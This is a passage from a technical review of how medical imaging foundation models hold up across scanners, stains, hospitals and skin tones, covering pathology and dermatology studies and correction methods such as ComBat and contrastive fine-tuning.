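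The real shifts were less regular than this, but Thiringer and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another. For most pairs of scanners, the points lay systematically to one side of the line where the two are equal. For the two identical Hamamatsu machines, they lay almost exactly on it. The probabilities therefore depend on the scanner, but these plots cannot show which scanner's probabilities are right because they do not compare them with how often patients had high-grade cancer.

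CONCH and CONCHv1.5 had the most stable embeddings and, on every task except HER2, the most consistent decisions, but the UNI and H-optimus encoders tended to have higher AUROCs. H0-mini, a small encoder trained to imitate H-optimus-0, gave more consistent decisions than H-optimus-0, but the probabilities predicted from its embeddings still shifted between scanners. Larger pretraining collections didn't reliably help.

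Virchow2 was among the least stable encoders in the Karolinska test, although it did well on the PathoROB robustness index. PathoROB measures whether tiles of the same tissue type stay close together in the embedding space across hospitals, while the Karolinska test measures whether an encoder can still distinguish one breast tumour from another after a change of scanner. An encoder can separate tumour from normal tissue at every hospital and still lose the finer differences between tumours.

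The study covers one cancer and one hospital's slides, and the team did not correct the colours of the images first. A laboratory that corrects them may see smaller shifts.

### Changes in staining

Staining may matter even more than the scanner. Li and colleagues used PLISM, a dataset in which the same tissue appears under several stains and scanners, to report how often a tile's counterpart under a different stain or scanner was among the ten tiles most similar to it. With Virchow2, the counterpart was in the top ten for 61% of tiles after a change of scanner, 31% after a change of stain and 16% after both. HERO did best, with 79%, 42% and 28%.

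In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) measured how staining variation affects classifiers that predict microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect that guides treatment in bowel cancer. They trained 300 classifiers on TCGA slides, 100 each on frozen embeddings from UNI2-h, H-optimus-1 and Virchow2, varying the random starting points, the data splits and the hospitals left out of training. They tested these and six published classifiers from other groups on 738 patients from another collection, SurGen. They then recoloured the SurGen slides to imitate weak staining, strong staining, and stain colours that were unusually similar or unusually distinct.

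Across all classifiers and staining conditions, AUROC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Each classifier's AUROC differed by 0.007 to 0.079 between its best and worst staining conditions. Classifiers with a higher AUROC on the original slides varied slightly less, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), so a hospital can't assume that its most accurate classifier is also its most stable. The simulation changed only the colour and strength of the stain. The team measured only AUROC, so a classifier that looks stable in this test could still give probabilities that shift with the stain.

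### The EGFR silent trial

In a silent trial, a classifier processes new patients' images as they arrive, but doctors don't see its results. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed silent trial for tissue. Its classifier, EAGLE, predicts from a slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which determines the first choice of drug.

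The EAGLE team fine-tuned the Prov-GigaPath encoder instead of freezing it, training all 1.1 billion weights together with the attention pooling and the classifier on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. This took about nine hours on 24 graphics processors. The results therefore show what fine-tuning can achieve with thousands of labelled slides, but are only indirect evidence about small classifiers on frozen embeddings.

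| Test slides | Images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, internal | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, three scanners | 241 to 294 per scanner | 0.870 to 0.884 |
| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |

The team reports an overall external AUROC of 0.870 on 1,484 slides, but that total includes most of the Mount Sinai slides three times, once for each scanner. The scores were lowest at the two European hospitals, which had small test sets.

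Mount Sinai's slides show the same pattern as Karolinska's. EAGLE's AUROC was nearly the same on all three scanners, but its scores still depended on the scanner, even after fine-tuning on thousands of slides. On the 224 slides scanned on every machine, scores from the Philips scanner had a correlation of 0.83 with scores from each of the other two scanners, whose scores had a correlation of 0.94 with each other.

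The silent trial ran at Memorial Sloan Kettering from May to August 2024. The team restricted the main analysis to samples from the original lung tumour, because EAGLE's AUROC on metastases had been only about 0.75. Its AUROC was 0.890 on 197 such samples from the original tumour, measured against full gene sequencing. EAGLE's results were ready a median of 44 minutes after the laboratory registered the sample, compared with about two days for the hospital's rapid gene test.

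The team also simulated using EAGLE to decide who needs the rapid test. Patients with very low or very high scores would skip it, and everyone else would have it as usual. The team chose the cut-offs on earlier patients and compared the combined workflow with the rapid test's record on 1,685 earlier patients:

| Workflow | Rapid tests avoided | Negative results that were correct | Positive results that were correct |
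|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test for everyone, earlier patients | none | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Skip below 0.004 or above 0.999 | 18% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Skip below 0.038 or above 0.995 | 43% | 96.3% | 98.4% |

Skipping the rapid test saves tissue for full sequencing, which every patient would still need before starting a targeted drug. With 197 samples, the differences in accuracy between the rows could be due to chance.

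Some patients whom EAGLE wrongly scored as likely to have an EGFR mutation had mutations in related genes, such as ERBB2, that may produce similar-looking tissue. The EGFR-mutant cases it missed included biopsies that were mostly blood and samples of loose cells with no tissue structure.

The silent trial took place at the hospital that had supplied the training slides, so it tested EAGLE on later patients but not at a new site. Nobody acted on the results, so the trial also can't show whether using EAGLE would improve patient outcomes. The cut-offs may not work at other hospitals. If a scanner lowered every score by 1 before conversion to a probability, a prediction of 0.10 would become 0.04, almost low enough to skip the rapid test.

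Prospective testing has also begun for a lung-specific encoder, PulmoFoundation. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports its developers' tests at several centres on past and newly arriving cases, from biopsies before surgery to specimens examined after it. The developers compared PulmoFoundation directly with four general tissue encoders (Virchow2, UNI, Prov-GigaPath and CHIEF) using only past cases.

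## Results for dermatology

Doctors take dermoscopy images through a dermatoscope, a lighted handheld magnifier held on or just above a single mole or lump. The device fixes the distance and lighting and leaves out most of the surroundings. Clinical photographs come from ordinary cameras and phones, so they vary in distance, angle, focus, lighting and background. A pathology laboratory may own one or two scanners, but a clinic that accepts patients' own photographs receives images from almost as many devices as it has patients. Dermoscopy collections consist mostly of moles and skin cancers, while photographs also show rashes and infections.

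Dermoscopy images are usually easier to classify than photographs. Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu (2026), in *ADAPT*, fine-tuned several encoders on three datasets that contain both. With an encoder based on DINOv3, macro-F1 was 0.724 for dermoscopy and 0.538 for photographs on Derm7pt, and 0.478 and 0.405 on MILK10k. Photographs did better on MRA-MIDAS, where the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions, with 0.859 against 0.745 for dermoscopy.

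### The main encoders

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Learned from | Embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm Foundation (Google) | image–text pairs from the internet, then clinical skin images | text, then diagnoses | 6,144 |
| PanDerm | 2.1 million skin images | images only | 1,024 (large version) |
| MONET | skin images with text from the medical literature | text | 1,024 |
| DermLIP | about a million skin images with text | text | 512 |
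| ADAPT (2026) | 121,186 images from the public ISIC archive | images only | 1,024 |

Only 21% of PanDerm's pretraining images were clinical photographs, and 18% were dermoscopy images. Another 35% were small crops from whole-body photographs, and 25% were microscope images of tissue (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*).

Google's accounts of Derm Foundation's training data differ. Kiraly and colleagues report over 16,000 images. The Google team whose research they cite for the model also published *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a closely related model trained on 194,461 images from 41,290 cases.

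### Frozen encoders on dermoscopy images

*A Hierarchical Benchmark of Foundation Models for Dermatology* (Yuceyalcin, Yilmaz and Temelkuran, 2026) is the broadest comparison of frozen encoders. It used 12,345 dermoscopy images from Türkiye, divided into 40 lesion types. For each encoder, the team trained six kinds of small classifier on 9,860 images, tested them on 2,485 images from other patients, and reported the best one. The table gives weighted F1, which counts common diagnoses more than rare ones.

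| Encoder | 40 lesion types | Benign or malignant |
|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 69.8% | 96.4% |
| Derm Foundation | 69.5% | 96.0% |
| MONET | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| DINOv2 (giant size) | 68.0% | 95.6% |
| MedImageInsight | 65.5% | 97.5% |
| PanDerm (base size) | 64.1% | 95.6% |
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 58.8% | 94.5% |
| PanDerm (large size) | 36.7% | 91.8% |

Skin-specific pretraining gave little advantage over MedSigLIP, which learned from many kinds of medical image, or DINOv2, which learned from ordinary photographs. MedImageInsight was best at detecting malignancy but weaker on fine distinctions. It classified 28% of dysplastic compound moles, which can be a warning sign for melanoma, as ordinary compound moles.

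The malignancy column separates the encoders poorly because most lesions are benign, so even the worst encoder scored 91.8%. The team may also have grouped the 40 types incorrectly. Twelve of the 13 encoders scored lower on the 15 broad diagnoses than on the 40 types within them. The team added up the probabilities of the types to get the broad predictions, so a classifier that names the right type should nearly always name the right broad diagnosis.

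The evidence on PanDerm conflicts. Yan and colleagues report that linear probes on PanDerm beat the next-best encoder by 4.7% on HAM10000, a dermoscopy dataset, and by 9.0% on PAD-UFES-20, a set of photographs from Brazil. They mainly compared PanDerm with two encoders pretrained on ordinary images and one pretrained on skin images from the web, not with Derm Foundation. In the Turkish benchmark, the large version of PanDerm scored 27 points below the smaller one, which suggests a mistake in loading the model or preparing its images, but the smaller version also ranked tenth of 13. Sağlam and colleagues fine-tuned PanDerm on eight tasks and got an average macro-F1 of 0.597, compared with 0.613 for a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

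PanDerm's most striking frozen result also needs checking. On 680 dermoscopy images from 370 patients with invasive melanoma, a linear probe predicted which cancers had spread or would spread, with an AUROC of 0.964. Yan and colleagues report balancing the splits by cancer stage, but do not mention keeping each patient's images together. Large melanomas had several images each, so some patients may appear in both the training and test data.

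### How accuracy changes with the number of labels

The main evidence on how the number of labels affects Derm Foundation's performance comes from its launch announcement, Steiner and Pilgrim (2024), *Health-specific embedding tools for dermatology and pathology*. Google trained linear classifiers on its embeddings using 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a set of teledermatology cases, in which doctors diagnose from photographs sent to them. The classifiers beat both frozen and fine-tuned versions of a general-purpose encoder, by the largest margin at 12.5%. Derm Foundation was pretrained partly on teledermatology images, so this task probably favoured it.

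Yan and colleagues report that PanDerm needed 10% to 30% of the labelled images to match other encoders. The advantage was less clear in one two-class task in an earlier version of the paper, *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024). With 5% of the labels, PanDerm's AUROC was 0.749 and DINOv2's was 0.706, with wide, overlapping intervals. With 10%, they were 0.795 and 0.798.

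*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers trained on far fewer labelled photographs. It used SCIN, a collection of 6,517 images contributed by internet users, and grouped the conditions into seven categories such as inflammatory, infectious and pigmentary. The table gives the balanced accuracy of logistic regressions on frozen embeddings, for which random guessing would score 0.14.

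| Encoder | 10 labels per category | All training labels |
|---|---|---|
| DermLIP | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| MONET | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| DINOv3 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on skin cancer | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The team concludes that about ten labels per category recover most of the attainable performance. But training on thousands of labels shouldn't give worse results than training on 70, and it probably did because the team used the same untuned penalty for every encoder and label count. A tuned probe trained on all the labels might score well above 0.41, in which case ten labels per category would recover a smaller share of the attainable performance. An accuracy of 0.41 is also far too low for diagnosis.

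### Accuracy by skin tone

Most studies of skin tone use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light) to type VI (very dark). It was designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is only a rough measure of colour. Few datasets record Fitzpatrick type. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, reports that 2.1% of images in the datasets examined had a skin-type label.

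Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) is a dataset built to compare skin tones. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, collected 656 photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford's clinics. There were 208 images of skin types I–II (49 malignant), 241 of types III–IV (74 malignant) and 207 of types V–VI (48 malignant). The team tested three existing algorithms, all networks trained end to end, and compared them with the combined votes of three dermatologists. The table gives the AUROC for malignancy:

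| | Original test data | DDI, types I–II | DDI, types V–VI | Common diseases, I–II | Common diseases, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | – | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All three algorithms did worse on the darkest skin (types V–VI), but the diseases also differed between the groups. Daneshjou and colleagues matched each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis, or a similar diagnosis when they couldn't find the same one. As a result, 32 of the 48 cancers on types V–VI were uncommon kinds, compared with 7 of the 49 on types I–II. When the team counted only common diseases, the gap disappeared for ModelDerm and the dermatologists but remained for the other two algorithms. That comparison includes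 only 16 cancers on types V–VI, too few to determine how much of the gap is due to skin tone.

Kunwor and colleagues trained probes on frozen embeddings of DDI images to separate benign from malignant lesions. The difference in balanced accuracy between the best and worst of the three skin-type groups was 0.14 for DermLIP, 0.10 for MONET and 0.18 for DINOv3. Balanced accuracy was lowest on the darkest skin group for DINOv3, but on the lightest for the ResNet-50 trained on skin cancer.

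Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, about 17 of them malignant. If a classifier had 50% sensitivity and 70% specificity in every group, the best and worst groups would still differ by about 0.12 on average. The study therefore does not show whether frozen encoders are fair across skin tones.

The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found that AUROC was on average 0.07 lower on darker skin. This average covers many kinds of algorithm, and differences in disease between the groups could explain part of the gap.

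Fitzpatrick17k is much larger, with 16,577 photographs of 114 conditions. Its images come from online atlases, and researchers added the skin-type labels afterwards. Daneshjou and colleagues warn that the diagnoses have unreliable or unknown sources and that no biopsies confirm the cancers. A gap measured on this dataset may therefore partly reflect differences in label quality.

### Whether labelled images of darker skin close the gap

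Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned two of the algorithms on 60% of the DDI images and tested them on another 20%, repeating this with 20 random splits:

| Algorithm | Types I–II, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, before | Types V–VI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The gap closed for both algorithms with about 390 training images, about 124 of them of skin types V–VI. The training images covered every skin type and came from the same clinics as the test images, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the images of dark skin. Each test set also had only about ten cancers on types V–VI.

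The team fine-tuned every layer, so the result may not apply to a small classifier on a frozen encoder, which can't use features of dark skin that the embedding leaves out. Neither Daneshjou and colleagues nor Kunwor and colleagues tested whether adding a few labelled cases of darker skin to the training data of a frozen-encoder classifier would narrow the gap. A hospital can test this by training the classifier with and without those cases and comparing the two versions on the same patients with dark skin.

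Changing the training method is less reliable than adding new images. Three methods intended to make DeepDerm work equally well on images from different sources left it with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.63 on skin types I–II and 0.45 to 0.50 on types V–VI. *MIFR* (2026) trained an encoder to ignore skin tone and reduced the accuracy gap between groups from 6.9 to 2.7 points, but overall accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.4%. One of its intermediate versions widened the gap to 8.9 points.

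### Disease mix, clinics and cameras

Rikhye and colleagues provide the best evidence on performance at new clinics. They tested Google's model on cases from 22 San Francisco Bay Area clinics that had contributed no training data. The model uses up to six photographs and the patient's medical history, and the team counted its answer as correct if the reference diagnosis was among its first three suggestions.

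Accuracy was 82.6% on held-out cases from the original sources. At the new clinics it was 73.6% on photographs by clinicians and 70.7% on photographs by patients. Infections were more common at these clinics than in the training data, and acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles were less common. Resampling the new cases to match the original mix of diseases raised accuracy to 83.6% and 79.1%, so the change in disease mix explains most of the drop.

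The team found no association between errors and skin type, but only 63 patients had skin of types V–VI. With a group that small, an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Kiraly and colleagues state that Derm Foundation performs equally well across skin types, but they cite research by the same team, so the claim may rest on equally small groups.

The team then added cases from the new clinics to the training data, drawn from about 450 of them, and tested on the rest:

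| Version | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Whole model retrained, random new cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Whole model retrained, mostly unfamiliar diseases | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Last layer only, mostly unfamiliar diseases | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| The clinics' dermatologists | 77.8% | 86.8% |

Retraining only the last layer, which is close to training a small classifier on a frozen encoder, did as well as retraining the whole model. The choice of cases mattered more than the choice of layers to retrain. A hospital with a limited labelling budget should therefore first label cases of diseases that are common among its patients but rare in the encoder's training data. The new training and test cases came from the same clinics, so the improvement might not carry over to other clinics.

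Kunwor and colleagues also conclude that disease mix matters more than skin tone. Their ResNet-50, fine-tuned on dermoscopy images of moles and cancers, had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on similar images and 0.21 on SCIN. SCIN covers different diseases, but it also consists of ordinary photographs, so some of the drop could come from the change of image type.

There is little direct evidence on cameras. Rikhye and colleagues found no appreciable difference between camera models, but the model was recorded for only about 10% of their photographs. They also found that clinicians' and patients' photographs did not form separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. A linear probe might still separate the two groups, because such a plot discards most of the information in the embedding.

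Results also worsen when the setting or country changes. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 international challenge had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar dermoscopy images and 58.8% on a set chosen to reflect the variety seen in clinics. The melanoma review describes an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian patients that did poorly on White Americans, so the problem isn't limited to darker skin. PanDerm had a higher AUROC for melanoma than the other encoders on all seven outside datasets, but it may still have been less accurate on them than on familiar data.

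### Diagnoses without a biopsy

The proportion of diagnoses confirmed by biopsy varies widely between datasets. Every lesion in DDI was biopsied, as were all the cancers in HAM10000. In Rikhye and colleagues' study, three dermatologists made the reference diagnoses from the photographs and medical history. All three agreed on only 46% of the cases photographed by patients.

Dermatologists' labels can also be wrong more often for one group than another. In DDI, the majority vote of three dermatologists caught 84% of the cancers on skin types I–II and 40% of those on types V–VI. (The main text gives 72% and 59%, but 72% is too low, because they caught 93% of the 42 common cancers on types I–II, which is 80% of all 49.) They wrongly called 40% of benign lesions malignant on types I–II and 21% on types V–VI. For common diseases they ranked lesions about equally well in both groups, so they missed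 more cancers on dark skin partly because they were more reluctant to call a lesion malignant there.

Such errors can do a lot of harm to a classifier trained on few labels. If these dermatologists labelled ten cancers on light skin and ten on dark skin, they would label about eight of the cancers on light skin as malignant, but only about four of those on dark skin. The classifier would then be trained to treat the other six cancers on dark skin as benign. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a melanoma classifier trained on dermatologists' visual labels did significantly worse than one trained on biopsy results.

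If a classifier missed more cancers on dark skin than on light skin, but the dermatologists who labeled the test set missed the same cancers, it would appear equally accurate on both. Rikhye and colleagues' finding of no difference by skin type has this weakness, because they measured agreement with a panel.

Biopsies also introduce bias, because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious. The benign lesions in DDI are therefore harder to tell from cancer than those in an ordinary clinic, which probably explains part of the algorithms' low scores. A hospital testing a skin cancer classifier should use biopsy results where they exist and follow up the other lesions long enough to find missed cancers, with the same follow-up for every skin type.

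## Reducing the effect of site differences

A hospital whose classifier does worse at a new site can change the images, the embeddings, the encoder or the labelled data used for training. The remedies differ most in the data they need:

| Remedy | What it changes | Needed from the new site | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain normalisation | Image | Nothing in advance | A reference slide |
| Stain augmentation | Training images | Nothing | Several encoder runs per image |
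| Per-site standardisation or ComBat | Embedding | A batch of unlabelled images | The site of every image |
| Adversarial removal | Embedding | Nothing | Labelled images from two or more sites |
| Training on paired scans | Downstream classifier | Nothing | The same slides scanned on several machines |
| Robustness fine-tuning | Encoder | Nothing, or unlabelled images | Graphics processors |
| Local labels | Training data | Labelled images | An expert's time |

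Most of the direct comparisons use tissue slides, so a hospital working with X-rays, CT or skin images has less evidence to go on.

### Changing the image

Stain normalisation recolours every slide to look as if one laboratory had stained it. The widely used Macenko method has four steps:

1. Convert each pixel's brightness to optical density, the negative logarithm of the share of light that passed through the tissue. On this scale, the contributions of the two stains add up.
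2. Find the two main colour directions among the slide's pixels. These are its own versions of haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink).
3. Calculate how much of each stain every pixel contains.
4. Rebuild the image with the same amounts but with the stain colours of a reference slide.

The Reinhard method matches only the average and spread of each colour channel to those of the reference. Like the Macenko method, the Vahadane method separates the stains, but it uses a different algorithm.

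None of these methods helps reliably. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings from one hospital and tested them at others. Macenko normalisation raised balanced accuracy on kidney cancer subtypes by 1.9 points with UNI and 4.3 with CONCHv1.5, but lowered it on lung cancer subtypes by 2.7 and 3.9 points. In *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained on one batch of slides failed on a second batch prepared from the same tissue blocks at another time, even after normalisation.

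Colour can be a sign of disease, so colour normalisation removes some useful signal along with the differences between laboratories. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) trained a logistic regression on 37 colour measurements, with no information about shape, and it detected oral cancer with an AUROC of 0.725. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on images recoloured to imitate five laboratories, testing on each laboratory in turn. The AUROC was 0.894 with small random colour changes during training, 0.883 with Reinhard normalisation, 0.865 with Macenko and 0.827 with Vahadane.

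Stain augmentation randomly changes the colours of training images. With a frozen encoder, the hospital embeds several recoloured copies of each image and trains the classifier on all of them, keeping each patient's copies in the same fold. On frozen embeddings from the tissue encoder Phikon, Hua and Zhou's linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.879, and a small neural network trained on two recoloured copies per image reached 0.923. Part of this gain may come from the change of classifier. The test also favoured augmentation because the simulated laboratories differed only in colour.

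Hua and Zhou's models did much worse on real patients from other institutions. Two versions of the ResNet-18, one with ordinary training and one with extra training for stain robustness, scored about 0.95 on held-out images from the original collection. They scored 0.58 and 0.50 on 1,264 images of 150 outside patients. Hua and Zhou mainly blame magnification, since cells in the outside images appeared about twice as large as in the most magnified training images. A hospital should therefore check the physical size of a pixel before correcting colour.

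### ComBat on one number at two sites

The simplest correction to an embedding is per-site standardisation: for each of its numbers, subtract the site's mean and divide by the site's standard deviation. ComBat, which researchers developed for gene-activity data, is a more careful version. It models each number as

z = α + xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the number's overall average, x holds patient characteristics that the user wants to preserve, such as age or diagnosis, and β is their effect. The site's shift is γ (location), its stretch is δ (scale), and ε is the remaining variation between patients. The corrected value is

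z′ = (z − α − xβ − γ) / δ + α + xβ

Estimates of γ and δ from a site with few images are unreliable, so ComBat pulls each one towards that site's typical value across all the numbers in the embedding.

Suppose one number is 1 in healthy people and 3 in people with TB at site A. Site B's machine doubles the number and adds 3, which gives 5 and 9. If half the patients at each site have TB, site A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and site B has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. With A as the reference and no patient characteristics in the model, α is 2 and site B has γ = 5 and δ = 2. A healthy patient at B becomes (5 − 2 − 5)/2 + 2 = 1, and a patient with TB becomes (9 − 2 − 5)/2 + 2 = 3. A threshold of 2 would have flagged everyone at B before the correction, but it now separates healthy people from people with TB at both sites.

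Now suppose the two machines are identical, but 80% of the patients at A have TB and only 20% at B do. The site means are 2.6 and 1.4, and the whole difference comes from disease. ComBat treats it as a site effect and moves both means to 2.0:

| Patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TB, site A | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Healthy, site A | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TB, site B | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Healthy, site B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

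Most TB patients are at A and most healthy patients are at B, and the gap between those two groups has shrunk from 2.0 to 0.8. If patients in each group vary around these values with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC across both sites falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

The user can protect the disease signal by including the diagnosis in x. ComBat then estimates the effect of TB by comparing patients within each site. This works for training data if every site has patients with and without TB. But new patients don't have a diagnosis yet, and correcting test images with their true labels would leak those labels into the evaluation.

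This weakness may partly explain why ComBat lowered Carretero and colleagues' robustness score in 34 of 48 configurations, although it slightly helped one classifier in the liver audit. Kömen and colleagues found that stain normalisation and batch correction (the family of methods that includes ComBat) reduced errors across hospitals but did not eliminate them.

### Training the site out of the embedding

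Adversarial removal trains a small network, the adapter, to transform the frozen embedding so that another classifier can't tell which site it came from. The adapter's output goes to both a disease classifier and a site classifier. Between the adapter and the site classifier is a gradient reversal layer, which passes the numbers through unchanged but multiplies the training signal by −μ on its way back. The site classifier therefore learns to recognise the site, while the adapter learns to minimise

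disease loss − μ × site loss

A larger μ removes more site information but risks removing more of the disease signal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that such an adapter made the hospital much harder to predict from frozen tissue embeddings and maintained or improved disease classification. When Hua and Zhou applied the same idea to their ResNet-18, the mean AUROC fell from 0.894 with ordinary training to 0.887, and the worst result at any laboratory fell from 0.869 to 0.835.

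Adversarial removal has the same problem with prevalence as ComBat. In the earlier two-hospital example, a site classifier that detects only the disease would identify the correct hospital 90% of the time, so the adapter can't remove all information about the hospital without also removing information about the disease.

Paired scans avoid this problem because two scans of one slide show the same patient with the same disease. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) kept eight encoders frozen and added two terms to the loss of the attention-based classifier. Their paper, *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, is another version of the bowel cancer study described earlier. The first term pulls together the classifier's internal representations of the same spot on different scanners and pushes apart those of different patients. The second penalises differences between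 the final predictions for the two scans. Once trained, the classifier needs only one scan per patient.

In this version, two images from the same outside patient received the same predicted survival class 90% to 93% of the time for six of the encoders. The extra terms raised this above 95%, with similar or better accuracy. They also helped predict whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73 and agreement from 83% to 97%. Giving the terms too much weight lowered accuracy, and the best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and task, so the method needs separate tuning data. Of the remedies covered here, this one had the strongest test on outside patients with known outcomes.

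### Fine-tuning the encoder

Correcting the embeddings may not fully remove site differences. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, a July 2026 study, plotted H-optimus-0 embeddings of the same tissue from several scanners and found that a change of scanner mostly looked like a constant shift, which ComBat could remove. But the embeddings matched much better across scanners after the team fine-tuned the encoder's inner layers, so the team concluded that correcting the encoder's output can remove only part of the scanner effect.

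The July study fine-tuned ten tissue encoders. Their mean PathoROB robustness index, which is higher when similar embeddings share a tissue type instead of a hospital, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Downstream scores improved less. The average correlation with measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The headline gain of 43% in overall performance is based on rankings, so it looks larger than these changes. With few labels, F1 on tissue patches rose for six encoders and fell for four, and the changes ranged from −1.2 to +3.7 points.

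*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, from November 2026, points out that the July paper doesn't describe its training method, so other teams can't reproduce it. The November study published its own method and code. It used a public set of 46 tissue types in which the same 16,278 locations appear under every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. Each training step takes 900 locations under two of these combinations and, in its basic form, minimises

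loss = −log( e^(sᵢᵢ/0.07) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ/0.07) )

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between location i under the first combination and location j under the second. The encoder has to find the matching tissue among 900 candidates that all share one stain and scanner, so recognising the stain doesn't help. Training changes only low-rank adapters, which contain less than 5% as many weights as the encoder, and takes 100 to 200 steps.

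The robustness index rose for all seven encoders tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. The table compares the two studies on the encoders they share:

| Encoder | Before | After, July study | After, November study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

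In the November study, the mean AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks also rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038. But on TCGA patches, the share of nearest neighbours with the same cancer type fell for every encoder, by 0.010 to 0.030. On another TCGA test, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points across those 20. These drops may have occurred because the encoders stopped using hospital shortcuts, which are common in TCGA, or because they lost real information about the tissue. The experiments can't distinguish between the two. Calibration also worsened for four of the seven encoders.

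Neither study trained a classifier at one hospital and measured how well it predicted diagnoses or outcomes for patients at another. The November gains in the index are also somewhat overstated, because the team used the index to decide when to stop training. A hospital can download fine-tuned versions of some encoders, including Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k, but to use one it has to re-extract its embeddings and retrain its classifier.

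In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of LoRA with strong changes to the images. On three tissue datasets, the adapted embeddings showed fewer signs of which dataset they came from. The team concludes only that the embeddings "may" be more robust.

Vardi and colleagues did test across hospitals, though only on cancer subtypes in TCGA. They trained LoRA adapters and a classifier on 300 labelled patches from one hospital and 300 unlabelled patches from the target hospital. An extra loss term pulled the two hospitals' embeddings together class by class, with the classifier's own predictions as provisional labels for the target. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, compared with a classifier on the original frozen embeddings:

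| Test | UNI, lung | CONCHv1.5, lung | UNI, kidney | CONCHv1.5, kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target patches used in adaptation | +6.0 | +8.1 | +3.2 | +10.8 |
| Other patches from the target hospital | +5.3 | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.8 |
| Target classes split 70/30 | +1.7 | +2.5 | +1.9 | +6.2 |
| No target patches, four labelled hospitals | +2.2 | +2.0 | not tested | not tested |

Aligning class by class reduces the effect of prevalence differences but doesn't remove it, since the gains shrank when the class mix at the target hospital differed from that in the training data. Most of the gain didn't require changing the encoder. For UNI on lung cancer, a small network trained with the same loss on frozen embeddings raised accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%, and the adapters reached 84.9%.

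### Changing the training data

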